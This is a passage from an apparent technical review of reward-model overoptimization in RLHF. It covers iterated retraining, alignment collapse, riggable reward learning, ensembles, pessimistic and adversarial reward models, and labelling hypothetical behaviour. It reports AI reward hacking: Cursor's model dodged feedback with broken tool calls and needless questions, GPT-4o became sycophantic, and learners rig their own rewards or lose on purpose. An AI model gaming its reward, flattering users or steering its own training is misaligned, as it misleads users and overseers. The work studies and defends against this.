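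This is a good argument for labelling only what the policy does, and it also holds for a policy that keeps getting stronger, as long as retraining keeps pace. The stakes are often low during ordinary training, since nobody acts on the responses a policy writes for practice. When they are low, sixty-seven steps of exploits waste only computing time, unless they do lasting damage to the policy. FAR AI's post gives an example of a low-stakes error in deployment. A self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for a crash. Someone with the right stickers can delay the passengers, but the penalty still discourages the car from crashing.

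The argument fails if one mistake can do permanent damage. Even the team that labelled at step 100 let through 1.4 steps' worth of exploits, or about 360 responses at 256 per step. If the exploit is response C and a deployed system acts on it, the first one may already do permanent damage. The argument also stops applying when labelling stops, as does Ross and Bagnell's guarantee.

Christiano adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a situation could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks important enough to reverse. The formal argument assumes that the training objective measures each decision's value correctly, and continual retraining doesn't provide such an objective.

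### How the policy shapes its own reward data

In iterated RLHF, the policy affects how people repair the reward model, because the policy's outputs become the data for the next reward model. The labelling example leaves out this effect. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes how it changes training.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Ĵ(θ, φ) is the average learned reward that the policy earns, minus the KL penalty, and φ\*(θ) is the reward model that best fits labels on that policy's outputs. A small change in the policy then affects its learned reward in two ways:

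total effect = ∂Ĵ/∂θ + (∂Ĵ/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the scores as fixed. The second, the steering term, captures how the policy's outputs change the next reward model and how that change affects the policy's own scores. PPO and similar algorithms leave it out.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that including the steering term is equivalent to training on a corrected score. In a simplified version, which uses direct ratings and counts only a label's effect on the response it describes, the correction is

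−(r̂ − r) · s

where s measures how easily a label on the response moves its score. In the three-response example, the focused model overrates C by 7 points. With s = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the correction, C's score falls from 2.0 to −1.5. The score for A was already right, so it stays at 1.0 and the policy prefers A.

Without the correction, the policy pursues C, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on its outputs can then reinforce the errors it exploits. They call this failure alignment collapse. It is surprising because online labels seemed to remove exploits in the Atari experiments. The reward model's capacity may explain the difference. In one of their simulations, an action is a point in ten dimensions, the true reward is a sharp peak, and the reward model is a small network. The network receives five new labels per round for 4,000 rounds and trains on only the latest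 50. The ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while a policy trained with the correction reached it.

Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could make ordinary iterated RLHF work much better. Yao and colleagues cite the result as a problem that scaling does not address, which may be true of larger policies but was not true of larger reward models in these simulations. The simulation still raises a concern about decision-focused reward training, because the labels came entirely from the current policy's recent behaviour and that policy still became overoptimized. It did not test a stronger policy on the finished reward model.

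The mathematics assumes that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates and that its training loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks don't meet the second condition. The correction also has a practical problem. It contains the true reward r, so anyone who could compute it for C would already know that C is bad.

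They therefore also tried a substitute, which in its simplest form is the change in a response's score between the two latest reward models. If new labels have just lowered the score, it was probably too high and may still be, so the method pushes the policy further away from that response. But if no label has yet affected C or anything similar, C's score hasn't changed and the correction is close to zero, so the method can only speed up a correction that labels have already begun.

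The language-model experiment fits this reading. The policy was a version of Llama-3.2-1B, and another copy of that model supplied the preference labels. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A separate model then compared the trained policies' answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

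| Correction | Wins against ordinary iterated RLHF | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labeller's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Uses changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first version had access to preferences that the ordinary method never saw when choosing among responses, so its lead comes partly from extra information. The second is the fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. They also trained only the last layer of the reward model, and such limited capacity would make collapse likely.

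*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had already described a risk of making a policy take account of its influence on the reward model. In its example, a child decides which career to value by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Wanting to be a banker leads to a reward of 10, because that goal is easy to achieve, and wanting to be a doctor leads to a reward of 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can get more reward by asking the mother.

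Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the learner's actions change which reward it can expect to end up with. A learner may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward it is considering to steer the result toward the one it prefers. If the parents are sure to agree, the answer only reveals a fact that was already settled, and the learning is uninfluenceable.

Preventing rigging isn't enough by itself. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it may choose to reverse that goal. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting White to win, so its choice can't shift the expected result. It reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

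The policy that supplies the labelled outputs also partly determines what a real reward model learns. Ordinary training gives the policy no direct incentive to use this influence, because the gradient leaves out the steering term. Restoring the term looks safe in Gauthier and colleagues' set-up, where labels always reflect the true reward. But if a policy could sway the people who label its outputs, the term would reward it for doing so.

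### Products that learn from their users

Some companies already retrain deployed systems on feedback from users, which gives them far more data than paid labellers could supply. In 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, said it turns billions of tokens of user interactions with its coding model into reward signals and produces a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's account, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often after this training and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

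The model also learned to hack the reward. It avoided negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both tricks seem to work by avoiding judgement, since users can't reject an edit the model never makes. A shorter interval between versions would not expose such a trick, because the missing feedback never arrives. Someone has to notice that it is missing and change what the reward measures. The available description doesn't say whether Cursor trains a separate reward model, so the case is evidence more about fast feedback in general than about where to label.

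A ChatGPT update from April 2025 failed in a different way. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated GPT-4o became sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline tests missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial had rated it well. The new reward had also weakened the influence of other reward models. Collecting the same ratings faster would probably have made matters worse, since users' approval was both the flawed reward and part of the test. OpenAI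 withdrew the update after users complained, so the mistake was at least reversible, in Christiano's terms.

Labellers' mistakes limit the argument for online labelling. Greenblatt defended it on the explicit condition that people are hard for the AI to fool, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learner may exploit human biases even by accident. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful right one 60 percent of the time. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly will score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't correct the error, and collecting them more often means the policy trains on the error sooner.

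## Protecting against errors the labels do not reach

Frequent labelling catches an exploit only after the policy has produced it. If a single exploit could do serious damage, or if labelling has stopped, the reward model has to be safe on behaviour that nobody has judged, though it need not be accurate there.

### Low scores are enough

In the regret inequality, the overoptimization term is r̂ − r, averaged over the trained policy's responses. If the learned reward r̂ never exceeds the true reward r, this term can't be positive, and the bound becomes

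Regret ≤ (r − r̂, averaged over π\*'s responses)

In the three-response example, a focused model that scored C at −50 would be wrong by 45 points but do no harm. A team could therefore use all its labels on A and B and still protect a stronger policy, if something else kept C's score down. *From Curiosity to Caution* states the requirement: the adjusted reward should not exceed the true reward, and it should be close to the true reward for good responses.

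Meeting both parts at once is difficult. Response D, which has a true reward of 3, is also unlabelled, so a rule that lowers the scores of unlabelled responses lowers D's along with C's. The policy then stays with A, which avoids a loss of 6 from C but misses a gain of 2 from D. If the reward model can't tell C and D apart, trying an unlabelled response is worthwhile only when more than three in four of them are like D, since the expected gain and loss are equal at that point (0.75 × 2 = 0.25 × 6). Pessimism makes sense when bad surprises do a lot of harm, but it gives up some of the benefit of a stronger policy.

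### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The simplest form of pessimism keeps the policy close to the labelled data, as a KL penalty does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does this more directly, using next-token probabilities to detect responses unlike the reward model's training data and lowering their value during training.

*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that penalties on the policy's whole distribution treat every unusual response alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate it. Its own method gives each response a separate penalty. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. It does this well for familiar kinds of response and badly for strange ones, so its error can serve as a measure of strangeness:

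adjusted score = r̂ − λ · (prediction error)

The experiment used best-of-n sampling with up to 512 answers per question from an unchanged 3-billion-parameter policy. Each cell below gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 answers. The predictor learned only from responses to the first set of questions.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
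| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best. That approach protects well against a bad reward model, but it is a poor way to find unusually good answers. Some of the penalty's gain may come from formatting, since it favoured answers in the requested format in the paper's worked examples.

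The method also can't detect every kind of unusual response. The predictor works from the reward model's own features, so if a bad response produces the same features as a good one, the prediction error will be small. Larger predictors reproduced the features more closely but gave slightly worse final accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

### When every member makes the same mistake

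Another warning sign is disagreement between reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Using the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

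Suppose all five members score A correctly at 1.0. The table shows three possible sets of scores for C, whose true reward is −5. A policy that can produce both responses chooses C if C's combined score is above 1.0.

| Five members' scores for C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1, −2 | 0.4 | −2 | −1.32 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

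All three rules work when the ensemble members' errors differ widely. If all but one member share an error, only the minimum rule works, and if every member shares it, none of the rules work.

Coste and colleagues found little sign of the last case. With a gold reward model as the true reward, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Under PPO, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the policy's gold score.

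Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later showed that the three rules are versions of one formula:

combined score = −τ · log(average of exp(−r̂ᵢ/τ))

where r̂ᵢ is the score from member i. A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient as τ, so that the combined score becomes more cautious as the KL penalty weakens. In the one-dissenter case, C's score is 1.33 at τ = 1, 0.79 at τ = 0.5 and 0.16 at τ = 0.1. That is the right direction, because C took over the policy in the earlier example when the penalty was weak. But in the bottom row the score stays between 1.8 and 2.0 for every τ. The formula also assumes that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they may be.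 With only five members, the estimate of the variance is itself off by about 70 percent.

Shared errors were common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels instead of a gold model's. They also pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, so that the reward models built on them would have less in common. Ensembles of these reward models did better than ensembles built on one pretrained model. In one best-of-n summarization test, a larger reward model scored the summaries they chose above the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for single reward models.

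Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that the ensembles did not prevent. On one task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labelled data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's outputs were lists. Summaries doubled in length. They argue that an ensemble's members disagree usefully about borderline cases near the data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it. The five networks in the divided-grid experiment didn't have this problem.

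Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no way of combining the scores can fix this. If all members score C at 2, C could be worth 2 and they are all right, or it could be worth −5 and they are all wrong by 7. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer, can show which is true.

Adding members helps less than one might expect. If members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging J of them is as good as averaging

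J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for panels of four, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and no way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. The policy answered correctly only 3 percent of the time, though, so the test could have missed modest differences.

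Training makes the problem worse, because the policy can still find the errors that every member of the ensemble shares, even if the ensemble blocks the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators improved at first. Later, its true accuracy on mathematics problems fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

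Disagreement between reward models can also be misleading near the data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold score. For ordinary responses it was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement would mostly have added noise. For responses from a policy trained to attack one of the reward models, it was −0.70, but part of that stronger correlation comes from the attack's design, which selected for responses that the second reward model scored very low.

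### Rehearsing the attack

A team can also search for overrated responses itself before a stronger policy does. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. Have a base policy write 64 responses to a prompt, and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a response from a reference policy.
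3. Keep fitting the original preference labels at the same time.

In effect, the reward model minimizes

(score of the selected response − score of the reference response) + β · (error on the labels)

This can correct C's score without a label for C. If the search selects A, lowering A's score conflicts with the labels showing that people prefer A to B. No label covers C or D, so if the search selects either one, its score falls without such a conflict.

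The search also has to find C. If the base policy produces C once in 1,000 responses, C appears among the 64 for about 6 percent of prompts, which is often enough for training to lower its score. If the policy produces C once in a million responses, C appears for only about one prompt in 16,000.

Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

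| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not. The policy also moved much further from its starting point than the search used to prepare the reward model, since choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues warned that KL divergence is a poor way to compare search with training, but the result suggests that the protection can extend beyond that search.

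The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points higher than the result from the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mostly replaced the penalty. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. In this second task, the model that supplied the labels also served as the true reward.

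The theory behind the method is more limited. It guarantees a result close to that of any best-of-n policy that the labelled data cover, provided that some setting of the reward model matches the true reward exactly. The guarantee does not apply to a policy that relies on D.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses a stronger attacker, the trained policy described earlier. More than 80 percent of its attacks succeeded against leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary response and labeled as the worse of the two, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

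No person judged those pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if one reward model scores it highly and another scores it very low, so a good but unfamiliar response could be labeled the rejected response in a pair. When the attacks stop working, the reward model is safe from that attacker, which began as an 8-billion-parameter model, but a larger policy might still find errors to exploit.

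A team can block a known exploit without changing the reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for image generators. If a detector recognizes a known exploit, it cancels any positive reward from the preference model, so a score of 2 becomes 0 while a score of −1 stays the same. Images without the exploit get no bonus for passing the detector, so the policy does not gain a new score to exploit. However, somebody has to discover each exploit before the detector can block it.

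### Labelling what no policy has done

Pessimism can't separate C from D, but a label can. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, obtain labels for behaviour that no policy has produced. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from random exploration. It then uses that model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It invents four kinds of sequence:

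- ones on which several reward models disagree
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to expose reward hacking
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the reward model considers unsafe
- ones unlike anything labelled so far

The second kind lets the user reject a false high score before any policy trains on it. It resembles the search by Xu and colleagues, except that the user decides whether the score should fall. If the sequence turns out to be like D, its score can go up.

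Reddy and colleagues compared this with labelling the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward model, which is close to decision-focused reward training. In their navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During labelling it started near the goal, so it rarely went near the trap. They then used the finished reward model to guide an agent that started in the upper right.

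When trained on labels of the policy's own behaviour, the reward model detected none of the unsafe states. The agent never completed the task from the new starting point and fell into the trap 75 percent of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

This experiment is among the closest to a direct comparison of focused and broader labels on a finished reward model. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that labels from the original starting point would miss the trap, and they describe it as a sanity check. The second agent also had a new starting point and was no more capable than the first. In a car-racing game, where the starting conditions stayed the same, ReQueST still did better than labelling the policy's behaviour. A script that knew the true reward supplied all the labels.

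The invented behaviour has to be informative and possible to judge. A setting in the method controls how realistic the sequences must be. Unrealistic sequences were essential in the navigation task, because realistic ones never reached the trap, but the most realistic setting worked best in the racing game. With a language model, it is easy to produce unusual text but harder to find the few unusual responses that matter and are still clear enough for people to judge.

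### Choosing among reward models that fit equally well

Several environment models can serve the present objective equally well, as Sharma and colleagues showed. Their robust decision-focused learning chooses the one with the

highest average return over a range of possible rewards, subject to a return of at least δ on the present reward

Sharma and colleagues tested the robust model on a chemotherapy simulator, using a simple linear model of how tumours respond. The present reward put most of its weight on shrinking the tumour, and the range included rewards that gave more weight to side effects. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's plans shrank tumours by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more, both achieved about 50 percent. The robust model did better on average even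 when it was required to match the ordinary model's return on the present reward, so robustness did not have to lower that return in this test.

It also didn't require broad accuracy. The robust model's typical error in predicting the drug's concentration was 1.70, compared with 3.94 for the ordinary decision-focused model and 0.14 for a model trained purely to predict. The robust model was better for planning than the purely predictive model because its errors mattered less across the range of rewards.

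The analogous choice for reward models would use a range of policies instead of a range of rewards. Among reward models that fit the labels equally well, a team would pick the one that trains good policies of several strengths. Suppose three focused models all score A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, but score C at 2.0, 0.9 and −5. A policy that can't produce C gets the same result from all three, but a stronger policy that can produce it does badly with the first model, which scores C above A, and equally well with the other two. The team should therefore reject the first model and can keep either of the others.

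Sharma and colleagues could calculate how well every plan would do, because they had a simulator and a formula for each reward. A team choosing among reward models doesn't know the true reward of the policies those models produce. It could assume the worst. The method of Xu and colleagues does roughly this by favouring, among reward models that fit the labels, one that gives a searching policy little reward.

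It could also pay people to judge a few responses from each policy. With five candidate reward models and three test policies for each, 200 judgements per policy would come to 3,000, which is affordable because people would judge only finished policies. The 15 training runs might cost more than the judgements. If a policy produced C in 1 percent of its responses, 200 judgements would have about an 87 percent chance of including at least one example.

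### Which stronger policies are covered

A policy that is stronger only because it trains longer or samples more is the easiest to prepare for. The team already has the model, so it can train it longer or sample more from it in advance and label the outputs. This would probably have exposed the repaired reward's failure in the glucose task.

A larger policy, or one with a new skill, is harder to rehearse for, because the team may have no way to find the same exploits in advance. A penalty on unfamiliar responses doesn't require finding the exploits first, and could still work if they differ from the reward model's training data. But if that data came from a weaker policy, much of what a more skilled policy does well will also differ from it, so the penalty discourages more good behaviour as the gap in skill grows.

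An ensemble's usefulness depends on whether its reward models make different mistakes, not on how the policy became stronger. Focused labelling makes different mistakes less likely, since every model learns from the same narrow set of behaviour and has to extrapolate from it. The hardest case for all these methods is a bad response with the same features as a good one. It resembles the training data, the models give it similar scores, and an attack that relies on their disagreement misses it.
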